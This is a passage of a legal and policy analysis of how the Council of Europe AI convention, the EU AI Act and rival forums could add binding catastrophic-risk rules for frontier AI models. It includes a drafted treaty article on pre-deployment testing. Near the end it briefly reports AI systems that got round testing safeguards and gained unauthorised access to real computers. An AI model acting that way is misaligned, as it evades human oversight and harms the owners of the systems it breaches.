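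The code of practice, which contains the list of catastrophic risks, binds only the companies that sign it. Schwab and colleagues add that no official technical standard for general-purpose models exists yet, and that the EU has since removed the European Commission's power to extend the code to companies that have not signed.

The declaration also does little to stop the EU from weakening Article 55, because it names the Act but none of the specific duties in it. The EU could raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations without breaching the convention. If it repealed the duties on frontier models, other parties could fairly question whether it was still keeping its promise to apply Article 16 to those companies, but the EU may amend its declaration at any time.

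Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Commission will monitor how the EU carries out the convention. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on frontier models, so the Commission would be checking its own enforcement. This is probably lawful, because under the commentary on Article 26, oversight functions should be kept at a distance from the executive but may sit inside government bodies. EU ministers have also told the Commission not to discuss national-security activities at the conference of the parties, which could keep the results of an intelligence agency's tests on a frontier model out of the discussion.

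The convention does not bind parties outside the EU to the AI Act, and neither Norway's declaration nor Ukraine's mentions the Act. An American developer that sells a model in the EU must obey Article 55 because the Act covers anyone who sells one there, and it would do so even without the convention.

The Act may still influence models outside the EU. Some researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues expect developers to build the EU's safety measures into every copy of a model, because a separate European version would cost too much. Others note that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe. The first view is more plausible for safeguards that change how the model behaves, and the second for paperwork such as risk assessments. Either way, the company is responding to the European market. The United States, where most of these companies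 are based, would have to ratify the convention before it owed the other parties even the loose duties in the table.

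## Ways to add catastrophic-risk rules, and the obstacles to each

The AI convention leaves nearly everything about frontier models to each government's judgement. Governments that want firmer rules could agree on how to interpret the current text, add a protocol to it, amend it, or write a separate treaty. Agreeing on an interpretation would probably be quickest, but it would add the least.

### A recommendation by the parties

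The conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret the terms that matter most for frontier models. It could advise that mass deaths count as an "adverse impact" on human rights, that a model is "available for use" as soon as a company's own staff rely on it, and that testing is always "appropriate" above a certain level of capability. It could also recommend which estimate of a danger governments should use, for example the more pessimistic one until the developer has produced good evidence against it.

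The conference also decides the format of the reports that Article 24 of the AI convention requires from every party. It could use them to ask which models a government has tested, who ran the tests and what would happen if a model failed. These questions would not require any testing, but a government that had done none would have to tell the other parties so. Under Article 23(6), the conference may also propose ways of bringing in outside experts, which might lead to a standing scientific panel.

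Only parties would take part, and a recommendation would not bind them, though it would carry more weight if all of them supported it. This favours acting early, because the first conference may have only five or six parties, most of them European, so unanimity is realistic. A government that joined later would find the interpretation already in place. But a recommendation could not set a deadline for reporting incidents or oblige a government to stop a model, because the convention contains no such duties to interpret.

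### An additional protocol

A protocol can create new duties, including thresholds, inspections and penalties. In an early draft of the preamble, the Council of Europe foresaw "further binding or non-binding instruments" on AI in "specific sectors". The final preamble refers instead to further instruments on "specific issues", which suits frontier models better because hospitals, banks and software firms may all use the same model.

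To adopt a protocol, the Committee of Ministers needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its 46 members (at least 24), so no single government can veto it. The protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and it would enter into force after five ratifications if its drafters followed the Council's usual practice.

A possible core group already exists. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, posted on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. Twelve of the 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and Türkiye, belong to the Council of Europe. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026),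 published a day later, gives the number of countries as 21.

The leaders of the twelve states asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. They did not propose a protocol, even though twelve states are at least twice the number needed to bring one into force. Their statement does not mention the AI convention, although Norway, Iceland and Moldova have signed it and the EU has ratified it.

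### One article on testing before deployment

A protocol article that required testing might read like this:

1. No developer may release a model in a Party's territory, or let its own staff there use the model for anything except testing, until the Party's authority has approved it.
2. This article applies to any model whose training took more operations than the limit in the annex, initially 10²⁶, and to any other model that has a capability listed there.
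3. A body independent of the developer shall test the model for those capabilities. The developer shall give that body access to the model's internal workings and to a version without safety training.
4. The authority shall refuse approval unless the developer has shown that the risk of mass death or lasting loss of human control is below the level set in the annex.
5. The developer shall seek approval again after any significant modification, and at least once a year.
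6. The authority shall send the other Parties a summary of each decision within 15 days.
7. The Parties may change the annex by a two-thirds majority. A change takes effect after six months for every Party that has not objected.

The first paragraph covers models that a company never sells, and it is unclear whether the convention covers these. The paragraph also applies to foreign developers, but only for what they do in a party's territory.

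The computing threshold in the second paragraph is California's, and researchers who have proposed treaties mostly want a lower one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggestions ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest would catch models trained with a hundred-thousandth of California's figure. Computing power is a convenient measure because regulators can count chips, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so any fixed threshold would let increasingly capable models through. The capability list is meant to catch those models. The threshold and the list are both in the annex, so the parties could update them under the last paragraph.

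Under the third paragraph, small countries would need help. Merlin Stein and others, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argue that public auditors with security clearance should run the most sensitive tests. Few governments have such auditors. The protocol would need a rule on when one party may rely on another's test results.

The fourth paragraph is the hardest to write. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that cannot answer difficult questions about viruses is probably no help to someone who wants to build a virus. But a model that answers them all may not be much help either, he says, because the laboratory work is also difficult. A government that blocked every model with a high score would block many harmless ones.

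Drafters could try to borrow a numerical risk limit from nuclear power. American regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will be damaged, and engineers can estimate that chance from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for an AI model. An authority might therefore never approve anything if it applied the fourth paragraph literally, and would be taking the developer's word if it applied the paragraph loosely.

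Still, the paragraph would settle who bears the burden of proof when a company and outside experts disagree about a risk, which Article 16 leaves open. The company would have to show that the experts were wrong before it could release the model. A precautionary approach may not reverse the burden of proof by itself, but a treaty can do so expressly, as this article does.

### An amendment

An amendment could put the same article into the convention itself. It could also remove "where appropriate" from the testing rule, restore reversibility as a factor in weighing risks, or narrow the research exemption. An amendment would bind every party, so no government could stay in the convention while refusing the testing. Because it would bind them all, any party could block it, so only small, uncontroversial changes have much chance.

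Governments could reopen the text before it takes effect. They did this with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose rules on deep-seabed mining had kept the United States and other industrial countries from joining. In July 1994, less than four months before the convention entered into force, the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that replaced many of those rules. Most of the industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

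Because so few states have ratified the AI convention, its signatories could do something similar fairly easily. But this could also reopen the compromises on private companies and national security, and governments that have since become more hostile to regulation might use the chance to weaken the treaty further.

### Whether the subject fits the Council of Europe

The convention's stated aim is to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could object that a protocol on engineered epidemics or runaway AI agents is public-safety law and belongs elsewhere. This objection is weak for epidemics, because the right to life covers mass death, but stronger for a loss of control that kills nobody, although a country whose institutions no longer decide anything is no longer a democracy. The UN's human rights chief seems to regard such risks as part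 of the job, having warned in September 2026 that AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026).

The convention's object limits how a party may use the existing text, for instance when it chooses measures for private companies, but not what governments may agree to in a new treaty. The Council of Europe's Statute also allows agreements on scientific, legal and social matters, and the Council already runs a technical standard-setting body, the European Pharmacopoeia. Under a 1964 convention, it sets mandatory quality standards for medicines in nearly 40 countries, and its experts revise them regularly without amending the treaty. A similar commission in Strasbourg could maintain test standards for AI models.

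The Statute places defence outside the Council's scope, and governments could change that only through an amendment ratified by two-thirds of the member states. A protocol could cover a company's civilian release of a model that an army also uses, but not a model that a defence ministry trains for itself. The national-security clause is easier to deal with because it comes from Article 3(2) of the convention, not the Statute. The drafters of a protocol could state that the clause does not apply to the protocol.

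Lack of interest may be a bigger obstacle than lack of legal power. The Council of Europe has been more reticent about catastrophic risks from AI than it was about genetics in 1997. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists four priorities, which are protecting human rights, transparency and accountability, ethical integration of AI, and global collaboration. On 2 October 2026 its Parliamentary Assembly described AI as "posing major threats", but it did so in a resolution about protecting workers, and the areas it named were people, the economy, jobs, education, public services and governance. When the Council signed a co-operation agreement with Microsoft that month, it again spoke of challenges to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has come closest to addressing catastrophic risk in the convention's commentary, which draws on the Bletchley Declaration but does not repeat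 its warning of catastrophic harm.

### Who could join, and who would need to

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The United States helped negotiate the AI convention and can ratify it at any time. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only under Article 31.

A January 2025 note by the Council of Europe sets out the procedure for joining, which can begin only once the convention is in force. China would then normally write to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation. The Council's secretariat would consult all 46 member states, whether or not they had joined the convention, and any parties from outside Europe. A group of diplomats who handle legal co-operation would examine the request before it went to the Committee of Ministers. Every party would have to consent. China would have five years to use its invitation and would have to contribute to the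 cost of running the convention.

Any one party could keep China out by refusing, and could cite the preamble in support. The preamble refers to extending co-operation to states "that share the same values" and opposes the use of AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship.

China may not want to join anyway. Brazil did not join the Cybercrime Convention until 2022, and India still has not. Villalobos and Maas attribute this partly to both countries' absence from the negotiations. They fear that AI could end up with two rival treaties, one led by the United States and its allies and focused on model safety, and another led by China and focused on sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

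Drafters could avoid Article 31 by writing a separate agreement. Villalobos and Maas note that some framework conventions have "implementation agreements" that outsiders may join without joining the main treaty. If the Council opened a testing agreement to all states, China could accept the tests without accepting the Council's position on censorship. European governments would have to decide whether to let China join on those terms.

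American ratification would normally need two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all senators vote. The administration has shown no wish to seek them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later the United States was not among the countries behind the September call.

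A testing protocol could still have some effect without either country. If Europe, Canada and Japan barred untested models, an American developer would have to submit to the tests or give up its customers there. Villalobos and Maas want a treaty to use market access deliberately in this way. But the method works much better against a biased hiring tool than against a catastrophe. The developer could release a model at home first, and if someone there used it to start an epidemic, the epidemic would reach Europe even if the model had not been approved for sale there. The protocol also would not apply to a dangerous model that never left a laboratory in California.

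### Proposals for a separate treaty

Nothing in the AI convention prevents states from making a new treaty. Article 27 lets parties apply other agreements on the same subject among themselves if these do not conflict with the convention's object and purpose, and Article 22 allows any party to give people more protection than the convention requires. The states that negotiated the new treaty would decide who could join and how many ratifications it needed, and it would bind only the states that consented to it.

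Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid global framework convention. Where governments already agree, it would set detailed duties from the start and create a body to verify compliance. Where they do not, it would set general duties and list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. The design is meant to prevent the usual delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after its parent UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after.

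Points of agreement are hard to find. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but almost any government can support those words without giving anything up. They also mention a possible ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. When they wrote in 2024, such a ban would have affected few products. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the same ban might outlaw much of the industry. The biomedicine convention's drafters were able to ban heritable gene editing because nobody yet depended on it, but people probably already depend on this kind of AI.

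In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges with nine possible protocols. Its aims are to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make decisions about it legitimate. The protocol on safety would sort models by risk. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, only an international joint laboratory would be allowed to develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody would be allowed to develop those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

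The promise of shared benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join, which the AI convention largely lacks. The joint laboratory is the weak point because governments would have to stop their own companies from building the most valuable models and hand that work to an international body. The leaders who signed the September call asked for much less.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers of models above a computing threshold could continue development only while a network of public AI safety institutes was satisfied with the risk. The institutes would examine each model at intervals during development, so a dangerous one could be stopped long before it went on sale. Private auditors would check the company's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used, and inspectors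 could check these reports against customs records, satellite images and electricity use. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

This proposal is the most concrete of the three and goes furthest towards the verification between states that the AI convention lacks. But it depends on institutions that do not yet have the powers it would give them. In Schwab and colleagues' study, the EU's evaluation body is the only one that can act on its findings. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and that governments may respond only after something has gone wrong. Events in 2026 partly support the point about late responses. The Hugging Face intrusion became public in July, and in September the leaders behind the joint call cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real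 computers.

### Arms control or human rights

Verification is a good argument for a security forum. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction usually have stronger inspection rules than framework conventions and put them in the main agreement. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party that suspects another of breaking the rules demand an inspection of a site in that country. A security treaty could also cover military AI, which the Council of Europe cannot.

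The UN Security Council can bind every member state at once, without ratification. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists. The Council has begun to take an interest in AI. In October 2026 France's foreign minister looked back on a series of events there that *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) calls unprecedented. But the United States and China, where a rule would matter most, can each veto it.

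Arms control has also worked least well for the weapons that most resemble AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but biology is harder to inspect because the same laboratory can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspections might have exposed companies' trade secrets. AI developers would raise the same objection about their models. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily than germs, but they would learn only how much computing power a company had, not what its models could do.

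The case for the human-rights treaty is that a state owes human-rights duties to its own people regardless of what other states do. Parties to an arms-control treaty accept limits in exchange for the same limits on their rivals, so each needs proof that the others are complying. A government that tests models before its citizens use them protects those citizens to some extent even if its neighbours test nothing, and it gives up little military or economic advantage. It can therefore accept testing, incident reporting and independent oversight without waiting for inspectors to check other states, and its own parliament and courts can hold it to them. The conference of the parties may also hold public hearings, which are rare in arms control.

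This argument fails for a rule that would hold a country back, such as a limit on how powerful a model may be or a pause in training. A government is unlikely to accept such a rule if the only evidence that its rivals are complying is their own reports to Strasbourg. These rules need inspections and the participation of the United States and China, so a human-rights treaty is the wrong place for them.

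### The rival venues of late 2026

Governments put most of their effort that autumn into other forums. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", the same phrase that weakens the testing rule in Article 16. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Its one advantage over the convention is that developers made the promises themselves.

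Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports. Every government could take part, which solves the problem of Article 31. But a year is very short for a treaty. The UN cybercrime convention took five years from the decision to negotiate it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to finish the work.

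Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, is seeking a global AI agreement through the group, whose members include the United States, China and India. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" for the agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

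A promise that humans will stay in control of AI is hard to keep because nobody knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The G20 issues political declarations by consensus and does not make treaties, so the compact would bind nobody. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), but it has not ratified the AI convention it signed in 2024. Ratifying would supply one of the member-state ratifications that the convention still lacks. Once the convention was in force, Britain would have to ensure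 adequate oversight of AI systems and share information about their risks as appropriate.

The G20 and the Council of Europe can work together, as they have on tax. In 1988 the Council and the OECD opened a treaty on co-operation between tax authorities, but only their members could join. In London in April 2009, G20 leaders asked for ways to help developing countries benefit from tax co-operation. By May 2010 the Council and the OECD had produced a protocol that opened the treaty to every country, and the protocol entered into force in June 2011. More than 140 jurisdictions now take part, including China.

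A declaration from Manchester could include a request for the same treatment of the AI convention. Changing Article 31 would need every party's acceptance, which is much easier to get from five parties than from fifty. However, the tax treaty had the advantage of helping governments collect money, and those that refused to co-operate risked being blacklisted as tax havens. A government that stayed out of an AI testing agreement would currently lose nothing unless the agreement's members were prepared to close their markets to untested models.
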